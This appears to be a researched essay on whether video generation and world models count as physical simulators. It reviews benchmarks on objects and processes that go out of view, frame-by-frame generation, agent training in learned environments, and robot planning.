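In tests by Zhang and colleagues, every type of model solved more than 98% of mazes after training, so the maze result isn't a fixed limit of generating frames in order. But they too found that a single bad move could ruin a solution. When they trained their model on corrected versions of its own mistakes, its success on a set of hard Sokoban puzzles rose from 50.0% to 78.2%.

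To avoid a dead end, a frame-by-frame model has to choose the correct turn before it has drawn where that turn leads. It might compute the later moves within its layers, as Leela does in chess, or it might have learned what good first moves look like. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues looked for future moves in their models' internal activity, so their results don't show which.

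## What do errors in generated videos show?

Outside researchers can't examine the weights of Sora or Google's Veo, so arguments about how these models work rest mostly on the videos they generate. Gary Marcus used mistakes in OpenAI's demonstration clips to argue that Sora wasn't modelling physics at all.

Marcus called Sora at best "a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks", rather than how it works. His main evidence was that things disappeared in its videos. In one clip he described in *Sora’s Surreal Physics*, a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt and has disappeared when the camera moves around them. In another, wolf pups appear and disappear. A physics engine would not normally make this mistake, because it keeps updating objects that are out of sight. Marcus concluded that Sora continues the picture smoothly even when doing so violates physics.

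He also predicted that more data wouldn't solve the problem. Real footage contains no vanishing wolf pups, so Sora can't have copied the mistake from its training videos. He blamed a flaw in how the system reconstructs reality.

If Marcus is right, a model's videos could become more realistic without becoming more physically accurate. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) tested Sora, Runway, Pika, Lumiere, Stable Video Diffusion and VideoPoet, all now old models, on Physics-IQ, a benchmark that covers fluids, optics, solid objects, magnetism and heat. The models solved some of the test cases, but their physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. The newer Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 fall well short of people on reasoning tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video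 generators look stunning but still can't reason*.

Millière replied to the argument from errors by saying that a model can produce flawed videos and still have a partial internal model. Research on open video models supports him. Wan, for example, represents which way a ball will roll and uses that representation to generate the clip, though it gets many other things wrong. Sora lost track of one person in the clip of the vanishing man, but it may still represent other people and objects.

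The strong sense allows even more room for error, since a simulator can have bad physics. Errors count against simulation only if they form a pattern that a simulator would be unlikely to produce. For example, suppose a model makes balls fall as if gravity were half its real strength. With real gravity of about 10 metres per second squared, a ball takes 0.5 seconds to fall 1.25 metres and 1 second to fall 5 metres. In the model's videos, it would take 0.71 and 1.41 seconds, so both times would be 41% too long. This constant proportion would suggest that the model applies a consistent rule with the wrong constant, either step by step or as a formula. If the ball took about 0.7 seconds from both heights, or if red balls fell faster than blue ones, the model would more likely be imitating typical clips.

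### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, looked for patterns like these in models they had trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They used a physics program to make simple two-dimensional videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball flying sideways as it falls. Their models, whole-clip generators similar in design to Sora, received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

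The models did almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the range in the training videos. For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model's average error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on correct videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 when trained on 30,000 videos, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million.

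If the models had learned the simple rule for constant motion, they would have handled any speed. Three further experiments suggested that they instead imitated the most similar training videos.

In one experiment, the training videos showed balls moving only at slow speeds (1.0 to 1.25) or fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down towards the speeds in its training videos. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the two ranges, the model generated the correct motion for most of the missing speeds.

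In another experiment, a model was trained on balls moving left or right at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0. When given a slower ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. A model trained only on balls moving right never did this, though it also made slow balls move too fast.

The third experiment used only red balls and blue squares for training. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, it immediately turned into a square, and when they showed a red square, it turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. In similar comparisons, the models prioritised colour, then size, then speed, then shape.

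These errors are strong evidence that the models hadn't learned a general law of motion, but weaker evidence that they aren't simulators in the strong sense. A network could still be simulating the ball's motion step by step with a bad transition rule, one that works only at familiar speeds and shifts other speeds towards them.

The timing of the errors could help distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose a ball starts at a speed of 2.0 and the nearest training speed is 2.5. A rule that closes a tenth of the gap in each frame would bring the ball's speed to 2.05 after one frame and about 2.33 after ten. A model that copied a remembered clip would move the ball at 2.5 from the first new frame. Kang and colleagues averaged the speed errors over all frames, so their error figures can't show which happened. The sudden changes of shape and direction look more like copying, although a bad rule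 could also produce such a change in a single step.

Kang and colleagues got better results when they tested new combinations of objects seen in training. In their scenes, a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight types, fall and collide. They kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% with 30, and 10% with 60.

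The models could also combine events in time. Researchers trained one model on some videos of two balls colliding and others of a ball bouncing off a wall. When a collision happened near the wall, the model correctly showed the struck ball then bouncing off it. The training videos contained no complete example of this sequence, so the model must have learned collisions and bounces in a form it could combine. A rollout would do this naturally, but a whole-clip generator might also do it by adjusting both events together until they fit.

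### Processes that go out of sight

A more direct test of the strong sense is to hide a process while it is happening. If someone draws a curtain in front of a leaking air mattress, a simulator computes the same series of states as it would without the curtain, including any mistakes caused by bad physics. A model that only continues the picture need not keep deflating the mattress, since the picture shows only a curtain for several seconds.

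*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, March 2026) introduces STEVO-Bench, a benchmark built around this comparison. It has 225 tasks in six categories: continuous processes, moving objects, changing relations between objects, cause and effect, transformations of materials, and the expected behaviour of people and animals. The tasks include a burning fuse, butter on a hot stove and a silkworm eating a leaf.

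Each task gives the model a starting image and a text prompt. The prompt describes a process starting and then something interrupting the view, such as someone holding cardboard in front of the camera, dropping a curtain or switching off the lights. After a while, the view returns. For models that let a user steer the camera, the researchers turned it away from the object and back, for example 30 steps to the right and then 30 to the left.

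They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the videos. It first removed those in which the process never started or the object never went fully out of sight. It then checked whether the process had advanced during the interruption, whether anything physically impossible happened, and whether the objects and background stayed the same apart from the expected change. A video counted as a full success only if it passed all three checks. Only the last four models in the table have camera control.

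| Model | Process advanced | Physically plausible | Coherent | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 7.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.1% | 42.1% | 59.1% | 0.9% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 1.4% | 68.5% | 67.1% | 0.5% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| LingBot-World | 3.4% | 40.7% | 76.3% | 0% |
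| Hunyuan-WorldPlay | 0% | 72.2% | 88.2% | 0% |
| GEN3C | 0% | 30.6% | 82.4% | 0% |

A scene where nothing happens can still pass the checks for plausibility and coherence, which is why Hunyuan-WorldPlay scored well on both even though none of the processes in its videos advanced.

The researchers also had Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate processes without any interruption. On average, the process advanced in 84.6% of these videos, and 46.2% were full successes. With the interruption, Ma and colleagues report averages of 17.4% and 12.4%. Their figures for the individual models average about 15% and 8% instead, but the drop is very large either way.

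Hiding the process from view mainly stopped it from advancing. Among videos in which the process did advance, about 55% were full successes when it stayed in view and, judging by the figures for each model, almost the same share were when it was hidden. In one example, with the process in full view, Veo 3 correctly showed an air mattress deflating through an open valve. When the prompt had someone switch off the light, the mattress was just as full when the light came back on.

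Veo 3 has learned enough to draw a deflating mattress, but it doesn't seem to keep deflating the mattress while it is out of sight. This is evidence against the model running a rollout of the whole scene. It is also evidence against the model using a formula for the mattress's height over time, because the formula would give a lower height once the light was back on, whether or not the mattress had been visible in between.

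The camera-controlled models usually froze the scene while the camera turned. When they kept a process going, they tended not to follow the instruction to turn. In one video of a rocket launch, the user steered the camera to the right, but the view tilted up to follow the rocket. These models seem to have trouble changing an object without showing it. Ma and colleagues also tested VMem, a model with a separate memory for earlier views. It reproduced the first image accurately, but objects came back unchanged.

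The results also bear on Marcus's prediction. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3 are much newer than the version of Sora he criticised, yet about a third of their videos failed the coherence check. In one Veo 3 video, a rectangular sponge became round while something blocked it from view. Google has since released Gemini Omni Flash and Genie 4, which may do better.

### Other explanations for the drop

The training data may explain these errors. People rarely film butter melting behind a curtain, and when the lights go off and on again in ordinary footage, the room usually looks the same as before. Ma and colleagues suspect a similar bias in the camera-controlled models, which learn camera movement partly from computer-generated tours of static scenes.

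This may well be why the models fail, but it doesn't make simulation more likely. A system that steps a scene forward could learn how butter melts from videos of butter in full view, then apply the same rule behind a curtain. If a model needs separate examples of butter melting behind curtains, its knowledge of melting depends on what is visible. More such examples might teach it a state that includes things out of sight, or only what butter usually looks like when a curtain lifts.

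The errors may also come from how the models handled the instructions. The interrupted tasks have longer prompts, and the model has to fit a curtain, a pause and a return into the same clip. Ma and colleagues excluded videos that didn't follow the instructions, but a model might still treat "the lights switch off" as meaning that the action pauses. A slow process may also change too little for anyone to notice if the light is off for three seconds of an eight-second clip.

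A better comparison would keep the curtain in the prompt but have it drop beside the object. The instructions would be as complicated and the clip as long, but the process would stay in view. If the process then advanced as often as it does without a curtain, hiding it would be the reason it advances less often behind one.

The prompt may also help the models more when everything is visible. Wang, Chen and colleagues raised this problem with their example of a falling apple, which might fall only because the prompt mentions the fall. Similarly, when a prompt describes a lit fuse, the model can draw a burning fuse without computing how it burns. If the prompt helps in this way, the 84.6% overstates how much the models have learned about these processes. That would make the drop less surprising, but it would also remove a reason to think the models simulate what they show.

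The last concern is that an AI model, Gemini, judged the videos. Ma and colleagues had three people label 180 of them. Gemini agreed with a person 79.5% of the time on whether the process had advanced, and two people agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. Since most processes didn't advance, a judge who always answered "no" would also agree with people often. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.644 and the people scored 0.623. So neither Gemini nor the people could judge progress very reliably.

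Random mistakes by Gemini would bring the visible and hidden results closer together, so they can't explain the drop. Gemini's errors could explain it only if Gemini missed progress much more often after an interruption. This could happen to some extent, because watching a mattress sink is easier than comparing its height before and after a dark interval. The researchers also counted progress only if three separate judgments agreed, which makes misses more likely. But only a very strong bias would turn a rate near 85% into one near 15%.

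Even if the drop is entirely real, a model might still run a forward simulation of only what is in view. It could simulate a mattress while it is visible, stop when the light goes out, and reconstruct the missing interval later. Or it might compute how far the mattress has deflated but draw it as it last appeared, as the chess network Leela does when it finds the winning move but plays another. That wouldn't count as simulation in the strong sense.

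### Later tests with a moving camera

Two benchmarks from June 2026 also make objects leave the picture and return. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 9,600 videos with a benchmark called WRBench. In one task, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed. The camera turns away and then back, by which time the cat should be on the bed. In some videos it was still on the floor, and in others it had vanished or there were two cats. Sometimes the cat never left the picture because the model moved it along with the camera.

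The object went out of view and came back clearly enough to judge in only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos. For models controlled only by text, this happened in 1 to 13% of videos, because the object usually stayed in view. These models include Kling and Hailuo, which had some of the highest scores for what was visible.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to bring an object back in the state it was in when last shown, and that larger models do no better. In one pair, the version with 14 billion parameters brought the object back in 18.2% of videos, compared with 13.8% for the version with 1.3 billion, but its score for the state of the returned object was lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.66. These scores average how confidently a small AI model gives the right answers to yes-or-no questions about the video, so they are not success rates.

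Objects that should have changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, came back into view in the right state less often than objects that should have moved. The gap was largest for GEN3C, which scored 0.56 for changes in place and 0.71 for moves. GEN3C keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene as it looked before the camera turned away, so the record can't include what happened afterwards.

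However, WRBench doesn't reproduce the drop that Ma and colleagues found. Of the 23 models, 14 scored higher on an object's state after it returned than while it was in view. The two scores come from different sets of videos, so they don't show whether hiding an object helps or hurts. Some of the models also generate a new view of an existing video, and if that video already shows the event, the model doesn't have to predict it. WRBench supports the finding that models often freeze what they don't show, but it doesn't establish how much of the failure comes from hiding the object.

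In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with 360 reference clips in which the correct result is known. They made 196 in a game engine and filmed the other 164 indoors, with a camera that pans away from a process, such as powder pouring, and then returns. They didn't test Veo or Sora.

For each frame after the return, a program looked for the object and gave a confidence between 0 and 1, or 0 if it found nothing. The score was the average confidence across these frames. HunyuanWorldPlay scored highest, at 0.58. The score measures whether the object came back at all, not whether it had changed correctly. HunyuanWorldPlay passed 55.6% of yes-or-no questions about the object's identity, path and state.

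A model can also score well by not moving the camera. Among the models, LTX-Video scored second-highest on physics questions and highest on memory questions, at 57.0%, but it barely turned the camera, so the object often never left the picture. Chen and colleagues warn that such scores reflect an inactive camera rather than memory. They also checked the AI judge only on the reference clips, where people agreed with its answers 92.9% of the time. Those clips are likely to be easier to judge than generated videos with blurred or half-formed objects.

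More recent work doesn't show that the problem has gone away. *WorldMemBench* (October 2026) tested nine models on 260 cases and found that models that remembered unchanging scenes well were not necessarily good at updating events out of view. Their memory also got worse after the first return. Some developers now avoid the problem by having the model also generate what lies outside the picture, as in *Evolve in Panorama, Render in View* (2026).

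Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *World Observer*, criticise all three earlier benchmarks for testing mostly single objects in the middle of the picture and for relying on AI judges that mainly assess whether a video looks plausible. Lenient judging would inflate the models' scores, so it can't explain why they are low. But plausibility is too coarse a standard to distinguish a simulation that runs badly from one that has stopped. Choi and colleagues instead estimate objects' positions in three dimensions and measure how far each object has moved while out of view.

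For example, a car that drives at 5 metres per second and stays out of view for 4 seconds should be 20 metres further along when the camera returns. If it is 12 metres further along after 4 seconds and 24 metres after 8, the model may be moving it forward at the wrong speed. If it always reappears where it was when the camera turned away, no matter how long it was out of view, then the model has not updated its position in any computation that affects the video.

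## Do frame-by-frame models and planning systems count as simulators?

A model that generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action is performing a rollout, because it applies one rule repeatedly, starting each time from the previous result. If frames can serve as the state, every frame-by-frame generator runs a forward simulation by design, whatever happens inside its network. Anyone who denies that video models are simulators in the strong sense has to answer this argument.

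Let h_t stand for the history, meaning all the frames and actions before the player's next action a_t. The model assigns a probability to each possible next frame, and the program draws one and adds it to the history:

o_{t+1} ~ p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

If the history counts as the state, these two lines form a probabilistic transition rule. The argument doesn't apply to a model that generates all the frames of a clip at once, unless it extends a video segment by segment, as Sora 2 could.

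### The parallel argument about language models

The pseudonymous writer janus made the same argument about language models in the essay "Simulators". The essay dates from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*. Earlier writers on AI safety had debated a few imagined designs, such as an "oracle" that answers questions, and janus argued that models like GPT fit none of them.

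A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In janus's account, the text is the state and the model is the transition rule, comparable to a law of physics. The rule simulates the characters and events in the text. The same model can continue a recipe or a quarrel, depending on the starting text, just as the same law of physics governs a falling stone and a falling person.

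This account describes how the text grows, but little of what the network does between tokens. Zack M. Davis, who defended the essay on the AI Alignment Forum, agreed that language models "probably don't work by time-stepping forward a simulation", and suggested that janus might have chosen a different word. A model could convincingly continue an argument between two people without computing what either is thinking at each moment.

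The order of a text also needn't match the order of the process behind it. Someone may have written "8,051 = 83 × 97" by picking the two primes and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to find 83 right after the equals sign, and repeating the writer's steps in order wouldn't help. Similarly, a cooking video may open with the finished cake and then show someone sifting flour, so generating its frames in order isn't the same as simulating the kitchen forward in time.

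The strong definition requires a model of the scene's elements and dynamics. Stepping something forward is not enough, since even a video player goes from frame 30 to frame 31. Frames can serve as the required model only if they contain enough information about the scene.

### How much of the state is in the frames?

Frames work well as a model's state when they show everything that matters. For example, two neighbouring frames of a rolling ball show its position and speed, which is all a simple transition rule needs. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *World Models*, a survey of the field. If an agent can observe everything, the model's state may be the true state of the environment. If it can't, the model has to infer a state from the history of observations and actions.

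A frame-by-frame model has trouble with the ball that bounces off a wall behind a screen. Frames 3 to 7 show only the screen, and the ball should reappear in frame 8. A model that can use only the last five frames has five identical pictures of a screen, which would look the same if no ball had gone behind it. A model that can use the last seven also has frames 1 and 2, which show the ball's position and speed. But it then has to cover six frames of motion, including the bounce, in one prediction, because the previous five runs of the loop didn't move the ball in any picture.

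For the hidden ball, then, repeated prediction isn't a rollout. The network might still step the ball forward internally, perhaps using stored activity from earlier frames, or it might use a formula or a typical clip. So for anything out of sight, we still have to look inside the network, which the argument from repeated prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the output is also the state

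A game engine updates its list of objects first and then draws a picture from it, whereas in a frame-by-frame generator the frames are themselves the prediction. Such a generator can still meet the strong definition, which doesn't require the state and the output to be separate. In long division on paper, for example, the digits written down are both part of the answer and the starting point for the next digit.

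The test for a simulator is whether later frames depend on earlier ones in the way the scene's dynamics require. If someone edits a video of a moving ball so that the ball is in a different place in frames 29 and 30, a video player will still show it on its old path in frame 31. A frame-by-frame generator that has learned how balls move should instead continue from the new place.

The addition experiment by Tian and colleagues supports treating frames as a state when they record what the next step needs. When their model made a clip in separate passes, it could add reliably only if the video showed the running total.

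A frame-by-frame generator runs a forward simulation of whatever its frames show, provided that its rule for producing the next frame roughly follows the dynamics of the scene. The simulation is the whole loop of repeated passes through the network, each of which applies the rule once. Whether the network also simulates anything within a single pass is a separate question.

### Training agents inside a learned environment

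Some systems predict a compact state at each step instead of a frame. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits the 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term "world model". Wang, Deng and colleagues describe that paper's system as having an encoder, a dynamics network and a simple controller.

Suppose the task is to steer a car in a racing game. The encoder compresses a picture of the road into a short list of numbers. The controller chooses an action, such as steering left, by adding up these numbers with different weights. The dynamics network uses the list and the action to produce a probability distribution for the next list. The program draws one list from this distribution, the controller acts on it, and the cycle repeats. After the first picture, the controller can practise without the real game.

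Both parts of the strong definition hold here. The dynamics network steps a state forward, and the controller's actions depend on the result. The state can also contain things that a single picture leaves out, such as the car's speed, because the dynamics network keeps a record of earlier steps. If the learned rule is wrong, the system is still running a simulation, but a bad one, and the controller may learn to exploit the mistake, for example by driving through a barrier that the rule fails to make solid.

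The Dreamer series developed this approach. Its state has one part that is determined by what came before and another that involves chance. According to Wang, Deng and colleagues, DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and a related system, DayDreamer, learned on a real robot.

Practising in a simulator is different from running one, however. A trained controller may be able to act on its current observation without predicting future states, just as the chess network Leela can play without the search that produced its training targets. MuZero still applies its learned rule before every move. Whether an agent counts as simulating can therefore change between training and use.

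### Playable models

GameNGen, which imitates the video game Doom, uses frames as its state. The player presses a key, a diffusion model generates the next frame from recent frames and key presses, and the new frame becomes part of the input for the one after. Wang, Deng and colleagues report that it runs at about 20 frames a second. In a test, people told real Doom images from generated ones only 58 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

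Doom suits this method because it displays the player's health and ammunition on the screen. The loop can reduce the ammunition by one when the player fires, then use the new number in the next frame. But the screen doesn't show whether a monster that the player left in another room is still alive. Once the frames with the monster are too old for the model to use, its input no longer contains that information.

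Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates many kinds of world from a written description. It produces 24 frames a second, generating each from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). It has no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, so if the user returns to a place after a minute, the network has to find the relevant information about 1,440 frames back. Its visual memory extends back about a minute.

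Google also says that no game engine runs in the background. If the user bumps into a ball on the floor, the ball starts rolling. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 with a software agent called SIMA, which had a goal in each world and sent navigation actions to reach it. Genie 3 received the actions but not the goal. This removes one problem with ordinary text-to-video clips, whose prompts can reveal what happens. When an outcome isn't in the description, the model has to generate it from the frames and the actions. Genie 3 also lets users type in events, such as a change of weather, and the problem returns when they do.

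Through their generation loop, these models meet the strong definition for things in view, but the evidence is much worse for things out of view. Parker-Holder and Fruchter illustrate Genie 3's consistency with a group of trees that look the same each time they come back into view. Trees don't need updating, so a model can get them right by copying old frames. In STEVO-Bench, Genie 3 almost never kept a process going while the camera was turned away.

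Its successor, Genie 4, may keep part of its state elsewhere. Google announced it on October 27, 2026, and has so far opened it only to selected testers (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). Google's Gemini models plan in the background to keep the world consistent, according to *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026). If Gemini recorded that a character had set off for the village, updated that record and passed it to the video model, the character could keep walking while out of frame. It isn't clear whether Gemini does this. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift over time (Popular AI, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, 2026).

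### Robots that act on generated video

Some robot systems generate video to choose actions. UniPi, which Wang, Deng and colleagues discuss, generates a video of the task as a plan and then infers which movements would produce it. *WorldSimBench* (Qin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tests built around this method, with tasks in Minecraft, driving and robot manipulation.

Suppose a robot has to push a cup to the edge of a table. A video model receives the current camera picture and the instruction, and generates a short video of the cup moving. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, then compares neighbouring frames and estimates the action that leads from one to the next:

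a_t = d(o_t, o_{t+1})

If the gripper is 10 centimetres from the edge in one frame and 8 centimetres in the next, the action is to move it 2 centimetres towards the edge. The robot carries out some of these actions, takes a new picture and starts again.

The robot's actions clearly depend on the predicted future. Whether the system also steps the scene forward depends on the video model. A frame-by-frame generator does this in its loop, but a whole-clip generator produces the start and end of the push together, so a robot that uses one looks ahead without necessarily running a forward simulation. The inverse dynamics model doesn't change this, because it only infers actions from existing frames.

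The video also shows what the instruction asks for, which the robot may not be able to do. The model might draw the cup sliding to the edge even if the gripper can't reach it. Qin and colleagues reserve the name "World Simulators" for models whose videos follow physical rules and translate into workable actions. This standard is useful for robotics, but it covers only the quality of the videos, not how a model produces them.

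Other robots choose an action by predicting what each option would lead to. V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of the video encoder V-JEPA 2 trained further on 62 hours of robot data, predicts how its internal representation of the scene will change after a given action. The planner looks for a series of actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. The robot then carries out the start of the series and plans again. This is much closer to search in chess, because a learned transition rule steps a state forward and the choice of action depends on the predicted result. It's also faster than planning with a system that generates video, because it only has to predict the representation. Wang, Deng and colleagues give about 16 seconds of planning per action, compared with about 4 minutes when the system generates video.

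World-in-World, a benchmark that tests video models by having agents use them, found that how well a model followed the agent's actions mattered more for success at the task than visual quality, and that high visual quality didn't guarantee success.

### Physics engines that guide the picture

A simulator can also use physics software to compute the motion and a neural network to generate the images. In RealWonder, for example, a diffusion model turns motion from a physics simulator into video in four steps.

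Wang, Deng and colleagues describe a more complete version, OrbiSim, which has separate modules for physics and rendering. The first module stores each object's position, velocity and contact forces, and computes the next state from the current one. The second turns the state into images. If a box slides towards a wall, the first module calculates when they touch and how the box rebounds, and the second draws the box in that position. A robot controller can use the state directly, without the images.

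Systems that pair a physics module with an image network meet the strong definition in the same way as a video game. The physics module updates the state at each step, and the picture depends on that state as long as the image network follows its input. The image network doesn't need to simulate anything, so the success of these systems is no evidence that video generators learn to simulate by themselves. If anything, adding a separate module suggests that developers don't trust video generators to simulate physics on their own.

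The drawback of this division is that a physics module can simulate only what somebody has written equations for, whereas a model that learns from video can at least attempt a melting candle or a crowd. Wang, Deng and colleagues doubt that a larger model or more data would resolve this conflict.

### Updating what the camera can't see

*LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that models freeze whatever leaves the picture. If the user looks away from a dog that is eating, the dog is still in mid-bite when the camera returns. The system therefore separates the transition rule from the rendering rule, so that the world can change regardless of where the user is looking.

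LiveWorld approximates the state of the world with a fixed three-dimensional map of the background and a separate record of each moving thing. When the dog appears, a program detects it and places a virtual camera, called a monitor, where the user first saw it. In each round of generation, a video model makes a short clip, from the monitor's viewpoint, of what the dog does next. The system then uses depth estimates to place the moving dog in the three-dimensional map. When the user looks back, the system projects the background and the updated dog onto the user's view, and the video model generates the final frames using this projection as a guide. If the dog first appears partway through a round, the system generates the missing frames to bring the dog to the same point in time as the rest of the world.

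This satisfies the strong definition for the dog, with each round as one time step, if each round continues from the end of the last. The design allows this because the video model can take the immediately preceding frames as a reference. The output also depends on the updated positions, because the renderer follows them. The same video model does both jobs with different inputs, so a network that only generates clips can serve as the transition rule in a larger simulator.

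The simulation has gaps, though. The monitor's video model also receives a text prompt describing what the animal or person is expected to do. If the prompt describes the dog finishing its food, the model may not have predicted that without the prompt. The system also limits the number of monitors. When it reaches the limit, it drops the one farthest from the user, and anything that only that monitor was following stops developing.

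World Observer, by Choi and colleagues, generates the regions outside the user's view as well as those inside it. It produces one video of the user's view and a lower-resolution panorama of the surroundings in every direction. A single diffusion transformer denoises both together, and attention lets each video use information from the other at the same moment. When a cyclist rides out of the user's view, the panorama still shows the cyclist, and the model can use the panorama to generate the user's view when the camera turns back. The system works in chunks of 77 frames and starts each chunk from the end of the last.

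In effect, World Observer keeps frames as the state but makes them large enough to include what is outside the user's view. Between chunks, it steps the surroundings forward and bases the user's view on the result. Within a chunk, it generates the panorama and the user's view together, across all 77 frames, so the panorama doesn't come first. Its simulation is therefore coarser than a frame-by-frame generator's but covers more of the scene. A panorama can't show what is inside a closed oven or behind a wall. Choi and colleagues handle walls by placing several panoramic cameras in different parts of the scene.

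### Reading the state while the model runs

Almost none of these systems lets a user ask where an object is. Wang, Deng and colleagues collected 200 papers published between 2018 and June 2026. Of these, 163 presented a model, and the rest were mostly benchmarks and surveys. For each of the 163, Wang, Deng and colleagues checked what the system makes available while it runs.

| Available at runtime | Yes | No | Unclear |
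|---|---|---|---|
| Position or motion of the camera, vehicle or robot itself | 65 | 74 | 24 |
| Depth, object labels or other sensor data | 45 | 113 | 5 |
| A reward, or a signal that the task is over | 20 | 137 | 6 |
| State of other objects, or physical parameters | 6 | 157 | 0 |
| Repeated interaction, with each action affecting what follows | 87 | 56 | 20 |

The six systems in the fourth row are Playable Environments, TrafficBots, PIN-WM, GigaWorld-0, VectorWorld and OrbiSim. TrafficBots, for example, updates a list of road users and their states at each time step. The count leaves out Genie 2 and Genie 3, which Google described in announcements rather than formal papers.

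Users have good reasons to want this information. Suppose a company tests driving software in a generated street, and the car passes close to a cyclist. To score the test, an engineer needs to know whether the gap was 20 centimetres or a metre. The engineer can look up both positions in a traditional simulator, but with a video model, another program has to estimate the gap from the picture. If that program reports a collision, the fault could lie with the driving software, the video model or the estimate. The engineer may also want to repeat the run after changing the software, but the papers in the survey offer little comparable evidence on whether their models can reproduce a run.

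The strong definition doesn't require that anyone be able to inspect or interpret a system's state. A video game would still simulate its world if its makers removed every tool for inspecting it, and MuZero's hidden state is an unlabeled list of numbers. The table also supports this, since 87 of the systems respond to a series of actions but only six expose the state of other objects.

A readable state also would not prove that a system simulates. A developer could train a video model to output a ball's coordinates with each frame, but the model might compute those coordinates from the finished picture, in which case changing them would not change the video. In OrbiSim, changing the box's position changes both the picture and everything the box does afterwards.

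Wang, Deng and colleagues use a stricter standard. Their working definition of a rigorous simulator includes structured information about the state, physical consistency that users can verify, and reproducible runs. They conclude that world models can serve as simulators under restricted conditions but remain "a critical step away" from being simulators in the strict sense. A model could fall short of that standard and still run a forward simulation in Millière's sense, as GameNGen does for the parts of Doom that are on screen.
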